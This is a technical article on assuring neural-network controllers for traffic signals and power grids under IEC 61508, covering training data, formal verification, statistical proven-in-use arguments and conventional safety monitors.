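Under route 1S, an assessor has to examine whatever shaped a network's training as closely as the specification and compiler of conventional software. TR 5469 derives four criteria for the data from the hazard analysis. In the case of a failed detector at the crossroads, the first is that the data must include detector failures. Second, they must cover the reasonable variations, such as a detector stuck at zero or permanently occupied, in each of the eight lanes. Third, the examples must be sufficient in number and diverse. Fourth, the network's choices should stay the same when the situation varies in ways that a person would consider irrelevant.

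A reward-trained controller gets most of its data from a simulator, so developers also need evidence that the simulator is accurate. Suppose a car crosses the stop line every 2 seconds in the simulator but every 2.5 seconds on the street. A 20-second green then clears ten cars in the simulator but only eight on the street, and the network learns to end greens too early. The developers can find this error by comparing the simulator with recordings from the junction, but not by testing the network in the same simulator.

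Changing the training data to fix one problem can create another. In conventional software, engineers usually design the measures against different risks so that they can test each one separately. But retraining a network with 10,000 added hours of simulated detector failures may shift any of its weights, including those that made it serve the side road, so developers have to repeat all the tests, not only those for detectors. The assessor should also check what "validation" means in test reports, because machine-learning developers use the word for checking whether training has converged, not for the final check against the safety requirements.

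The training program is a T3 tool, like a compiler. Part 3 requires evidence that such a tool conforms to its specification or documentation, based on a combination of successful use and validation. A compiler's documentation defines the meaning of each instruction, so a correct compiler turns a correct source program into a correct executable. A training program's documentation only describes how it adjusts weights to improve a score, so the program can conform and still produce a network that leaves a car waiting for half an hour. Qualifying the tool therefore removes faults such as programming errors in the update rule, but the main evidence for the network has to come from checking its weights.

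Other tools in the chain fit the standard better. A converter translates the trained network into the form that runs on the controller, and developers can and should compare the outputs before and after. Converters often store the weights with fewer digits, which can reverse a close choice between two stages. TR 5469 states that Nvidia's converter TensorRT is certified, unlike the training framework TensorFlow. A supplier who relies on that certificate has to show that it covers the version and functions in use.

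A process failure analysis (PFMEA), which TR 5469 recommends for offline training, takes little effort and can find weak points in this chain. The developers work out how each training step could go wrong. Someone might save the wrong version of the weights, test the network on traffic data from its training set, or enter a walking speed in the wrong unit. An attacker could also plant misleading examples in the data, which is a particular concern when training runs on rented computers.

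The third edition of Part 3 will have a new Annex H with requirements for offline support tools, according to IEC's list of changes. The list doesn't mention training programs, so it is unclear whether the annex distinguishes them from compilers. IEC also moves the traceability requirements into a new table of activities that continue throughout the software lifecycle. The specification gap will therefore remain under the new edition.

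### How a proof about a network works

A computer can't list all the inputs when they are continuous, such as voltages. Formal verification can prove a bound on the network's output for a whole region of inputs at once. An invented example with a single input shows the method. Suppose all red scores higher than stage 1 by a margin that depends on one queue of x vehicles, where x lies between 0 and 20:

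margin = 3 − A + 0.8 × B

A and B are the outputs of two hidden units. A is x − 10, or zero if that is negative, and B is x − 4, or zero if that is negative. The developer wants to prove that the margin is always positive. Over the whole range, A lies between 0 and 10 and B between 0 and 16, so the margin is at least

3 − 10 + 0.8 × 0 = −7

This proves nothing. The calculation combines the largest A with the smallest B, although A is only 10 when the queue is full, and then B is 16. The verification program therefore splits the range and tries again:

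| Queue x | Largest A | Smallest B | Margin is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 to 15 | 5 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 15 to 20 | 10 | 11 | 1.8 |

All three bounds are positive, so the property holds for every x, including fractions that no tester would have tried.

Better programs split less because they track how A and B depend on x. For x from 10 to 20, both are straight lines, and the margin simplifies to 9.8 − 0.2x, which is at least 5.8. Where a unit switches on partway through a region, the program encloses the unit's output between two straight lines. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the verifier α,β-CROWN combines such lines with splitting. The verifier can process tens of thousands of regions at once on a graphics processor, and it reports the property as verified, falsified or unknown.

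An "unknown" result usually means that the verifier ran out of time. The effort needed for an exact answer can grow exponentially with the size of the network (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*). Developers can reduce this effort by keeping the network small and the region narrow, but they have to decide both before training.

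The verifier must itself be qualified as a tool in the middle class, T2, because it could miss a fault but can't introduce one. α,β-CROWN came first among the 13 tools listed in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). This is good evidence that it can solve many verification problems, but weaker evidence that its answers are correct. A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance, so they can penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. A supplier can strengthen the case by running a second, independently written verifier.

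Rounding can also make a proof fail to hold on the real controller. Many verification methods assume that the network calculates with exact real numbers, but both the verifier and the controller round their results, and may do so differently. When two outputs are nearly equal, rounding can change which one the controller chooses. Ladner and colleagues had to use one fixed software version for checking counterexamples, and treated those that met the output conditions only to within 10⁻⁴ as a separate category. A developer can allow for rounding by proving a larger margin than the property requires. If the verifier reports that the output for all red always leads by at least 0.01, and rounding in the verifier and the controller together can shift the difference by no more than 0.001, the property also holds on the real controller.

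### Results for power grids and signals

The most extensive results for grids concern networks that choose generator settings. A conventional program finds the cheapest settings that meet demand within the limits on voltages, lines and generators. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate this program on simulated grids of 57 to 793 buses. One type predicts the voltage at every bus, and formulas then give the line flows and generator outputs. It was 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than the conventional program.

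The team then used α,β-CROWN to calculate a ceiling for how far each quantity could exceed its limit if every load could take any value between 60 and 100 per cent of nominal. They trained one version of each network in the ordinary way. For another version, they calculated rough ceilings during training and added them to the penalty. The violations are in fractions of the nominal voltage:

| Grid | Units in each of three hidden layers | Time limit for a search | Proved ceiling, ordinary training | Proved ceiling, training with ceilings | Worst case in 5,000 tests of the latter |
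|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 100 | 100 s | 3.44 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 118 buses | 100 | 100 s | 1.32 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 300 buses | 150 | 300 s | 2.73 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 793 buses | 250 | 300 s | 53.0 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The true worst case for the largest grid lies between the 0.05 found in tests and the proved upper bound of 0.35. On a 400 kV line, 0.35 would mean 140 kV beyond the limit, so the bound is no use as a safety guarantee. The improvement over ordinary training is still large, and training the network for 793 buses took only 28 hours instead of 20.

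Some properties held completely. Giraud and colleagues proved that, on the 57-bus grid, the line flows calculated from the network's output stay within their limits across the whole range of loads. They also write that they verified all operational constraints on the larger grids, but there they mean that they obtained a ceiling on how far each constraint can be violated. A supplier who quotes this result should state which ceilings are zero.

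The second type of network predicts only the generator settings and leaves the rest to a conventional power-flow program. On the 118-bus grid, the team proved that the network's voltage settings for generators never violate their limits, though a short piece of conventional code could have ensured this anyway. The verifier can't handle the power-flow program, which finds its answer by repeated approximation, so there is no proof about line flows. In the tests, line flows did exceed their limits, and no such code can correct them.

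Other research on grids shows where weaker evidence replaces proof. *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024) uses α,β-CROWN to find generator settings that keep a grid stable despite uncertain renewable output and load. The network it verifies stands in for a simulation that would take seconds, so the guarantee depends on how accurately the network reproduces the simulation. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) formally verifies small systems but uses samples for medium-sized ones, where formal verification would take too much computation. It argues that enough successes with both methods make validity "almost assured" for the medium-sized systems, but an assessor would have to treat this as test evidence.

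Published proofs about trained networks for traffic signals are hard to find. *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states a precise requirement, that no more than 20 cars wait behind any light during the next 100 time steps, but its evidence is 1,000 simulated runs, which give an estimated probability with a confidence interval. *Specification and Verification of Distributed Embedded Systems* (2010) proves a rule with no time limit about a conventional traffic light design, that a pedestrian light turns green only if someone is waiting to cross. The model checker took 212 seconds to confirm this for every state the modelled system can reach. This was possible because people had written the design as explicit states and rules.

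### What a proof leaves open

Nearly all these proofs concern a single decision, which is not enough for a feedback controller. Marzari and colleagues find that tools for single decisions are mature, while proofs about many decisions lack even standard benchmarks. The main difficulty is that the range of possible situations grows with every decision. Suppose a lane starts empty, up to three cars can join it between decisions, and none is certain to leave. The proof then has to cover 0 to 3 cars after one decision, 0 to 6 after two, and the lane's whole range of 0 to 20 after seven. The two-minute limit on waiting spans 24 decisions, so the verifier includes combinations of queues that could never occur together, and may fail to prove a rule that the controller obeys.

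Engineers can avoid this problem by finding a condition on each decision that makes the whole sequence safe. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) does this for a simulated car that follows another on a highway. It first proves mathematically that the car stays safe if its controller always obeys certain conditions. It then derives a formula for the network's three outputs (brake, idle and accelerate), which engineers can use to verify the network or to monitor it while it runs.

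Engineers cannot apply this method to the two-minute limit without changing the crossroads network, because none of its thirteen inputs measures how long the side road has been waiting. If they added a waiting timer for each movement, they could require the network to select any movement that has waited 90 seconds, and a verifier could check this for single decisions. They would still have to prove separately that 90 seconds leaves enough time when several movements become due together, but that proof would involve only timers and minimum greens, not the network's weights.

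A grid is harder to verify because a proof about the closed loop must also cover the grid's physics. *Power System CBFs* (2026) reviews methods that compute bounds on every way the system could evolve after a disturbance. Researchers have verified a 30-bus system this way without simplifying the model. But the review finds no study in this line of work that verifies a whole system including a safety filter, which corrects dangerous commands in real time.

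Every proof also depends on its assumptions about the inputs. Giraud and colleagues' results don't apply if a load rises to 105 per cent of nominal, so someone has to add a conventional check that detects this and hands control to another program. The networks also receive only the loads as input, so the proof assumes that all lines are in service, as they were in training. Lines can trip, which is why the N-1 rule exists. At the crossroads, if a dead detector reports zero cars, the input is still inside the verified range and the proof remains valid for it, although the lane may be full.

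Finally, hazard analysts have to choose which property to prove before verification starts, as they would for conventional software. The 10-second clearance assumes that people walk at 1.2 metres per second. Someone who walks at 0.8 needs 15 seconds to cover the same 12 metres, so even a flawless proof that the controller follows the 10-second rule doesn't show that they can cross in time. In the Iberian blackout, voltage and generation changed from second to second. A proof that a network's settings respect the limits in a steady state is little evidence that they would do so during such a sequence.

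### Proposals to close the gap

*Locks for the use of IEC 61508 to ML Safety-Critical Applications*, a paper from the French industrial risk institute INERIS, concludes that the standard doesn't suit complex algorithms such as machine learning. It proposes a new safety lifecycle, a minimum level of transparency and explainability, and a demonstration of robustness through formal verification, testing and new metrics. A single supplier can't introduce a new lifecycle, because the assessor needs an agreed text to assess against. The call for robustness is easier to act on, but a robust network gives the same output when its input changes slightly, and that isn't always desirable. It should ignore noise in a voltage reading, for example, but one more car waiting at a junction sometimes justifies changing the signals. Developers therefore have to specify which small input changes should alter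 the output.

The most detailed method comes from the University of York. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe AMLAS, a process in six stages that runs alongside development. Each stage has a template for part of a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a stated use. The worked example in the paper is a road-sign detector. For the pedestrian rule at the crossroads, the stages might produce the following:

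| AMLAS stage | What the developer would argue |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The network decides when all red ends, and an early end could kill a pedestrian |
| 2. Requirements for the network | After 5 seconds of all red, all red must have the highest score |
| 3. Data | The simulator covers all queue lengths and detector failures |
| 4. Learning | The reward, network size and training settings suit the requirement |
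| 5. Verification | The check of all 38 billion inputs found no violation |
| 6. Deployment | On the street, the timer input is correct and the program runs these exact weights |

Stage 2 is the most useful addition to Part 3. It requires the developer to argue explicitly that the requirement for the network is equivalent to the requirement for the system, which gives the assessor a specific claim to challenge. Stage 3 treats the data as an encoding of the specification, so the assessor has a reason to review the data as strictly as a written specification.

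AMLAS fits reward-trained controllers less well, because Paterson and colleagues designed it mainly for supervised learning, in which people label each example with the right answer. At the crossroads, nobody knows the right signal stage for each traffic situation, so a reward and a simulator replace the labels. The developer has to extend the templates for AMLAS stages 3 and 4 to cover them. AMLAS also produces a safety case, whereas route 1S requires a grade from SC 1 to SC 4. IEC 61508 has no rule for converting a safety case into a grade, so the supplier and assessor should agree before training which evidence would justify which grade.

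## Arguing from failure-free operation

If a learned controller has run for years without hurting anyone, route 2S (proven in use) lets its supplier offer that record instead of the development evidence that route 1S requires. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, defends this idea with the example of a colleague whose company makes industrial sensors. The sensors' software has not failed for decades, but the company wrote it before the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. Rewriting it by the standard's methods would replace a program known to be reliable with one that might contain new bugs.

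Clause 7.4.10 of Part 2 sets the conditions for arguing from failure-free operation. The element must have a restricted and clearly specified function, the operating record must concern one specific configuration, and the earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close. The supplier must then show that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough for the SIL. Annex D of Part 7 gives the arithmetic for software as non-binding guidance.

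### From clean hours to a failure rate

Take a controller whose true rate of dangerous failure is exactly p per hour, the worst that the supplier's claim allows. The chance that it runs for T hours without such a failure is e^(−pT), where e is about 2.718. The supplier needs a record so long that a controller this bad would produce it only one time in twenty:

e^(−pT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 ÷ p ≈ 3 ÷ p

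This gives 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p. For 99 per cent confidence, the chance of seeing no failures at rate p must fall to one in a hundred, so T = ln 100 ÷ p ≈ 4.6 ÷ p. The same multiples, 3 and 4.6, apply to a function that acts on demand. If it fails on one demand in 100, the chance of 299 successes in a row is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5 per cent, so roughly 3 ÷ 0.01 = 300 demands without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that it fails less often than that.

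Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, apply the rule to the upper limit of each SIL band. Annex D itself, whose table Daniels and Tudor (2022) reproduce in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, applies it to the lower limit, which is ten times stricter:

| SIL | Upper limit of PFH | Failure-free hours, 95% | Failure-free hours, 99% | Annex D's hours, 95% | Failure-free demands for the upper limit of PFD, 95% |
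|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 3 million | 30 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 30 million | 300 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 300 million | 3,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million | 3 billion | 30,000 |

Braband and Schäbe quote 3 million hours for SIL 1, which they calculate from the band's lower limit of 10⁻⁶. The upper limit would give a tenth of that. They calculate their SIL 4 figure, 300 million hours, from the upper limit of its band, so their requirement grows only a hundredfold between the two levels when it should grow a thousandfold. The reproduced Annex D table gives 460,000 hours at SIL 1 for 99 per cent confidence but 3 million for 95 per cent. The first figure is almost certainly a misprint for 4.6 million, since higher confidence requires more hours.

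The worked cases below use the upper limit of each band because meeting it is enough to place a function within the band. This is generous, since the limit applies to the whole safety function. If the designers allocate a tenth of a SIL 3 budget to the software, its failure rate must be shown to meet 10⁻⁸ per hour, which takes 300 million hours of failure-free operation, the same as in Annex D. The certifier should take p from the safety requirements specification and the budget allocation, not from the band.

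These figures all assume that the record contains no dangerous failures. With one failure, the multiple required for 95 per cent confidence rises from 3 to about 4.7, provided the supplier leaves the software unchanged. Few suppliers would leave a known dangerous fault in place, and once they correct it, the record comes from a different program than the one being certified.

### Three records on paper

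A city region that runs the same neural network at 5,000 junctions accumulates 5,000 × 8,760 = 43.8 million operating hours a year, compared with 8,760 for a grid operator with one learned voltage controller. An emergency load-shedding scheme might have to act five times a year.

| Record | Claim | Time needed at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 junctions | SIL 3 | 30 million ÷ 43.8 million = 0.68 years, about 8 months |
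| 5,000 junctions | SIL 3, by Annex D's table | About 7 years |
| One grid controller | SIL 1 | 300,000 ÷ 8,760 = 34 years |
| One grid controller | SIL 3 | About 3,400 years |
| Emergency scheme, 5 demands a year | PFD below 1 in 100 | 300 ÷ 5 = 60 years |

An argument from failure-free operation cannot work for the grid controller at any SIL. Even for SIL 1, collecting enough operating experience would take so long that the owner would replace the hardware and much of the surrounding grid first.

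The emergency scheme's row shows a PFD below 1 in 100, which looks like SIL 2, but five demands a year put the scheme in high-demand mode, where the measure is PFH. One failure in 100 demands is then 0.05 failures a year, or 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is only SIL 1. A scheme that acts once a year counts as low-demand, but would need 300 years of failure-free operation to claim SIL 2. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, a chapter on the probability of failure on demand, points out that the standard's average PFD describes the unavailability of hardware between faults, tests and repairs, whereas the statistics assume the same chance of failure at every demand.

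Only a fleet of junctions accumulates enough operating hours for this argument. In 2013, Ladkin reported in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* that most people in the discussion thought it implausible that companies would have the necessary data, to the necessary quality, even for SIL 2. The quality of a fleet's data depends on conditions that Ladkin and Littlewood set out: runs must be independent, every failure must be detected, the likelihood of failure must stay constant, and future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as past ones.

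### Five thousand copies of one fault

The formula treats each hour as an independent trial. Software that keeps data from one run to the next can break this assumption. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that runs perfectly 65,535 times before a counter overflows on the next run. Ladkin and Littlewood accept such software if it regularly returns to a known starting state, and they count everything between two resets as a single run with one long input.

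Successive decisions by the crossroads network are not independent, even though the network has no memory, because the queue left by one decision is part of the next input. If the junction empties at night, the system resets, and a certifier could count each day as one run. The fleet would then have 1.8 million runs a year, and the total required would stay the same. A transmission grid never empties, and a disturbance at noon may depend on switching decisions from the morning.

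Pooling the junctions raises a harder problem. If the runs are independent, Ladkin is right to argue that a million runs of one copy and one run each of a million copies are very nearly the same experiment. But junctions in one region share weather, holidays and rush hour, and if their controllers also share weights, they respond to these conditions with the same faults.

Suppose the supplier starts the fleet on 1 March. It reaches 30 million hours in early November, before the first snow. If snow confuses the network, perhaps because drivers leave unusual gaps and the detectors miscount, 1,000 junctions might fail on the same evening. The record then contains eight months of evenings, however many junctions were running. Even if such an event could happen in any month, 0.68 years without one shows, at 95 per cent confidence, only that it happens less than 3 ÷ 0.68 = 4.4 times a year. The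 possible failure rate is

4.4 × 1,000 ÷ 43.8 million ≈ 10⁻⁴ per hour

which is a thousand times the limit for SIL 3 and ten times the limit for SIL 1.

Training a separate network for each junction would reduce shared faults, but it would also divide the operating record. The supplier would have 5,000 different programs with 8,760 hours apiece, and each would need 34 years to reach SIL 1. Retraining a shared network also divides the record, because replacing it every three months limits each version to about 11 million hours.

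### Failures that nobody records

A failure-free record counts as evidence only if people would have noticed any failures. Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect detection, including of failures hidden by some other event. This is reasonable for a thermal cut-out, since a burnt motor is hard to overlook, but it is a problem for a signal controller, because most dangerous decisions at a junction do not lead to a crash. If a driver gives up after ten minutes at a red light and crosses, there is usually no crash, and the log records only a long red phase.

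If the operator records only one dangerous failure in ten, the supplier needs ten times as many hours to support the same claim. For the fleet's SIL 3 claim, that is 300 million hours, or about seven years of operation. This correction requires knowing the detection rate, which usually takes an independent method of finding failures, such as reviewing a random sample of video.

Protective equipment also hides failures, for example when the roadside controller delays a stage that the network requested too early. This counts as a success in a claim about the complete installation but as a failure in a claim about the network, and the supplier has to recover it from the controller's fault messages. A supplier who wants to use the same network later with less protection around it needs a record of the network's own failures.

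Both counts depend on a definition of failure, so the missing specification is a problem here as it was for route 1S. Engineers can search the logs for traffic that waited more than two minutes on a side road, because that limit is written down, but they have no such criterion for an unwise choice of stage. On a grid, an expert panel may need months to decide whether a particular disconnection was correct. Red Eléctrica and the plant owners had incentives to classify the trips of April 2025 differently, and a supplier classifying its own controller's decisions has an incentive to favour itself.

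### Tomorrow's traffic

A failure rate depends on the inputs as well as the program, so a record of failure-free operation is evidence only for uses with the same distribution of inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distributions be identical, and use a maintenance mode to show why. Some critical programs enter such a mode and stop doing their normal job when they receive a certain combination of inputs, which the maintainers know but the customer may not. If that combination never occurred in the recorded history but occasionally occurs in the new plant, the program will occasionally fail there, even though the two sets of inputs differ only in that combination.

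A program can also have hidden inputs. In another of their examples, a developer assured the assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning, but when the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. At the crossroads, the list of thirteen inputs makes a hidden dependency less likely in the network itself, but the timer and detectors that supply those inputs contain their own software. An assessor can ask the supplier to run the same jammer test on the complete cabinet.

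The mathematics does not require the new use to be identical to the old. If every sequence of inputs is at most twice as frequent in the new use as in the old, the failure rate can at most double, and the supplier can allow for this with twice the hours of failure-free operation. But no such limit exists for sequences that never occurred in the old use. A junction beside a level crossing produces such sequences every day, and 5,000 ordinary junctions provide no evidence about them. The supplier also cannot rely on the new inputs resembling the old ones. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that software has many sharp choice points, so a small change in its use can change its behaviour completely. The network's scores change gradually with the traffic, but its choice of stage changes abruptly when one score overtakes another.

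The fleet covers fewer situations than one might expect from its hours. It makes about 31.5 billion decisions a year, but there are 3.6 trillion possible inputs, so a year of operation covers less than one per cent of them even if no input repeats. The six-week computer check described earlier is much better evidence for single decisions. Operating experience adds most on how drivers and queues behave over time, which that check cannot cover, but this is also where inputs are hardest to compare.

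Operating conditions also change. A new housing estate, a closed bridge or a bus lane alters the traffic, and so does the controller itself, because drivers move to routes with shorter waits. The traffic distribution recorded before a city-wide installation is therefore unlikely to hold afterwards. On a grid, each new solar park shifts the voltage readings a controller receives.

Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, finds the same problem in conventional software. Annex D recommends its approach particularly for operating systems. A customer might offer 100 million failure-free hours as evidence for an operating system, which is more than SIL 3 requires. But the full sequence of inputs between start-up and shut-down almost never occurs twice, and Ladkin does not see how anyone could show that future operation will repeat the recorded sequences.

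### Whether software can have a failure rate

Some engineers reject the whole calculation. Tudor (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, argues that a program either works in its context of use or doesn't, and that any randomness in its failures comes from the world around it. Daniels and Tudor develop this objection, and their best example is a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day. They also note that DO-178C, the civil aviation software standard, does not let developers assign failure rates to software based on its assurance level.

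The defenders agree that the program is deterministic, but they treat the arrival of an input that triggers a fault as random. A coin also obeys the laws of mechanics, and people still assign a probability to heads because they cannot predict the throw. On the leap year, Ladkin replies that the date is an input to such a program, and that no future date is among the recorded ones. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the failure to sample the dates a textbook mistake and no reason to give up statistics.

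Engineers eventually used statistical testing to show with high confidence that the software in the primary protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England met its requirement to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. A separate hard-wired system backed it up. By the rule above, supporting such a claim with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 failure-free demands. The method suits reactor protection because demands are rare and largely independent of one another. Daniels and Tudor accept that the assumptions may also hold for a software interlock without memory.

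The defenders have the better argument on the principle. Daniels and Tudor prefer development to a strict standard backed by formal proof, but they support this preference with nearly 30 years of good experience in aviation, which Littlewood and Strigini point out is also a statistical argument. However, the examples of misuse describe learned controllers quite well. A network trained before a new bus lane opened is in much the same position as the program before its first leap day, except that nobody can look up in a calendar when such a change will come.

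Sizewell B suggests a way to shorten the 60 years for the emergency scheme. A simulator can present 300 disturbances in an afternoon. The result supports a PFD only if the test includes disturbances in the same proportions as on the grid, and if someone can reliably tell whether each response was right. Engineers may have enough records to draw a fair sample of motor starts or routine short circuits, but they have little more than a few accident reports on the rare cascades that the scheme exists to stop.

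### Charging errors to the random-failure budget

Braband and Schäbe illustrate their proposal to charge a trained model's errors to this budget with a program that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by one measurement. For SIL 1 the safety function may fail on one demand in ten. They give 0.05 of this to the hardware and 0.05 to the AI, and divide the AI's share again:

0.05 = α + 2γ, with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125

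α is the chance that the program mistakes a left object for a right one, which is the dangerous error in this example. The program learns the average and spread of the measurements from samples, and γ is the chance that the true value of either lies beyond its assumed limit.

If the average and spread were known exactly, and the measurements followed the usual bell curve, a threshold 1.96 spreads above the average would give α = 0.025. With 100 examples to learn from, the method has to assume an average 0.23 spreads higher and a spread 1.19 times larger. The threshold moves to

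0.23 + 1.96 × 1.19 = 2.56

spreads above the measured average. More right objects then fall on the wrong side, so the safety margin costs some performance. This is an honest way to make a model pay for the limits of its data, which a bare test score doesn't do.

The calculation assumes a bell curve, and Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because they assume that the true model is known. At SIL 4 the same split leaves α = 0.000025, which puts the threshold about four standard deviations from the mean before allowing for sampling error. A hundred examples would contain practically nothing that far out, so they cannot show whether the curve has the assumed shape there. No such curve is known for the crossroads network, so its developers could only estimate its error rate from test situations. That estimate would depend on future inputs resembling past ones, as an argument from an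 operating record does.

A network's errors also come in clusters, as in the snow example. Adding its average error rate to a hardware failure rate gives a correct average, but that average doesn't show that many of the errors can occur in a single evening.

The proposal works best for a component that classifies separate events against a modest target. A detector of broken conductors could qualify if it recognised every break in about 60 independent recordings of real breaks, representative of future ones, since 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60. The assessor would still have to agree to depart from IEC 61508, and IEC kept its position on software failure rates in the 2025 draft of Part 3. Braband and Schäbe do not rely on the budget alone. They conclude by suggesting either using AI where a failure has no critical consequences or having a simple conventional system of the necessary SIL check every dangerous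 decision.

### Adding what the assessor already believes

The 3 ÷ p rule uses only the operating record, so a carefully verified controller and a hastily trained one need the same number of failure-free hours. Bayesian methods start from a degree of belief based on other evidence, such as proofs and development records, and update it as failure-free hours accumulate. Littlewood and Strigini regard this as a valid use of evidence about good practice and cite several methods for it.

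The single grid controller shows how much difference it can make. Suppose its assessor is 90 per cent sure, after verification, that it contains no dangerous fault. If it does contain one, nobody knows how often the fault would cause a failure. Call that rate λ. After T hours without failure, the expected failure rate is

0.1 × λ × e^(−λT) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−λT))

A fault with a high λ would probably have caused a failure by now, and a fault with a very low λ adds little to the expected failure rate. The worst case is in between, near λ = 1 ÷ T, where the expected rate is only about 0.039 ÷ T. After one year this is 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is within the band for SIL 1, whereas the rule without prior belief required 34 years to reach that band.

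The two results are not quite comparable, since one is an expected value and the other a 95 per cent confidence limit. More importantly, the worst case depends mostly on the assessor's belief. If the assessor is only 50 per cent sure, it rises to 0.28 ÷ T, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ after a year, and the controller misses SIL 1. Even at 90 per cent, reaching SIL 3 takes 45 years of failure-free operation.

The assessor therefore needs a good reason for saying 90. For conventional software, that reason could be experience with earlier programs built and checked in the same way. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposes an experimental test of a theory that derives a cautious prediction of failure-free operation from confidence that software has no faults. Learned controllers have hardly any comparable history in safety functions. A complete check of one property,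 like the 10-second pedestrian rule, can justify strong belief in that property, but not in the controller as a whole. An assessor should ask how the supplier arrived at the prior figure before looking at the operating hours.

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby have also worked out a calculation for two channels, which *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains. Channel A is complex and does the normal work. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, and it brings the system to a safe state when A fails dangerously. An assessor estimates the chance P_A that A fails on a demand, the chance P_B that B is imperfect, and the chance C that a common cause defeats both. The chance that the system fails is then at most

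C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

With P_A and P_B at 10⁻³ and C at 10⁻⁵, the result is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testing could plausibly support the figure for A, and verification could support the one for B, although neither channel comes close to the combined result by itself. If channel A is a learned controller, the network can therefore have a much higher failure probability than a direct claim would allow.

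Nearly all of the remaining risk in this example comes from common-cause failures. If both channels read the same vehicle detectors and C is therefore 10⁻³, the system fails on about one demand in 1,000, however good channel B is. The method also requires at least one guaranteed safe state, which a fast voltage controller on a grid may not have.

### What the third edition changes

*IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a message on a mailing list for system safety engineers, describes near-universal agreement that the present Annex D is not enough and much disagreement about what to add. Littlewood and Strigini object to the layout of the annex's table, which gives each failure rate as a range, because a user wants to show only that the rate is below the upper limit.

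Annex D remains guidance, but IEC lists its revision, with new wording, explanations and examples, among the main changes to Part 7. The contents list of IEC's 2025 draft shows a new title, *Statistical evaluation techniques for in service software elements*, and separate tables for demands and hours. It also shows sections on when a history is a useful guide to future use, examples of difficulties with the statistics, and claims under route 2S.

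The binding change is in Part 3, where IEC incorporates TS 61508-3-1, a technical specification from 2016, and extends it to SC 3 and SC 4. While IEC was still preparing that specification, Ladkin and Littlewood described it as a project to define when software counts as proven in use, with reference to Annex D. A supplier who wants SC 3 for a fleet of junctions will therefore have to meet written software requirements at that grade as well as the hours in the table. Even before IEC publishes the new edition, an assessor can ask for evidence on each of Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions, because the 2010 edition makes the supplier responsible for showing that the history fits the new use.

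## Guarding a learned controller with a conventional safety function

A supplier who can prove little about a learned controller, and can't wait decades for an operating record, may still be able to install it if something else keeps the equipment safe. In this arrangement, which is the most common, the controller has no safety function. The assessor instead certifies a conventional safety monitor that blocks or overrides the controller's dangerous commands. The controller still affects the risk, which depends on how often the monitor has to act and what happens afterward.

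### Leaving the controller without a SIL

IEC 61508 has allowed this from the start. Under the final draft of the first edition of Part 1, which IEC (1997) circulated, an owner may leave a control system outside the standard even if its failures place demands on a safety system. There are four conditions:

1. Evidence supports the dangerous failure rate that the owner claims for the control system.
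2. The claimed rate is not lower than 10⁻⁵ an hour, or one dangerous failure in about 11 years.
3. The owner has identified all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes and taken them into account in the safety requirements.
4. The control system is separate and independent from the safety systems.

These conditions make up clause 7.5.2.4 of the draft. A certifier who cites them should take the clause number from the 2010 edition, in case it has changed.

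The owner can't assume a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ for the controller in the risk calculation, even if the controller is far more reliable. In a summary reprinted in Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System*, IEC describes the condition as allowing for a failure rate above 10⁻⁵. HSE, the British regulator for workplace safety, applies the same limit and treats any control system with a lower claimed rate as safety-related. If a supplier advertises one dangerous error in a million hours and the owner enters that figure in the risk analysis, the network has to meet the requirements for SIL 1, which the arrangement was supposed to avoid.

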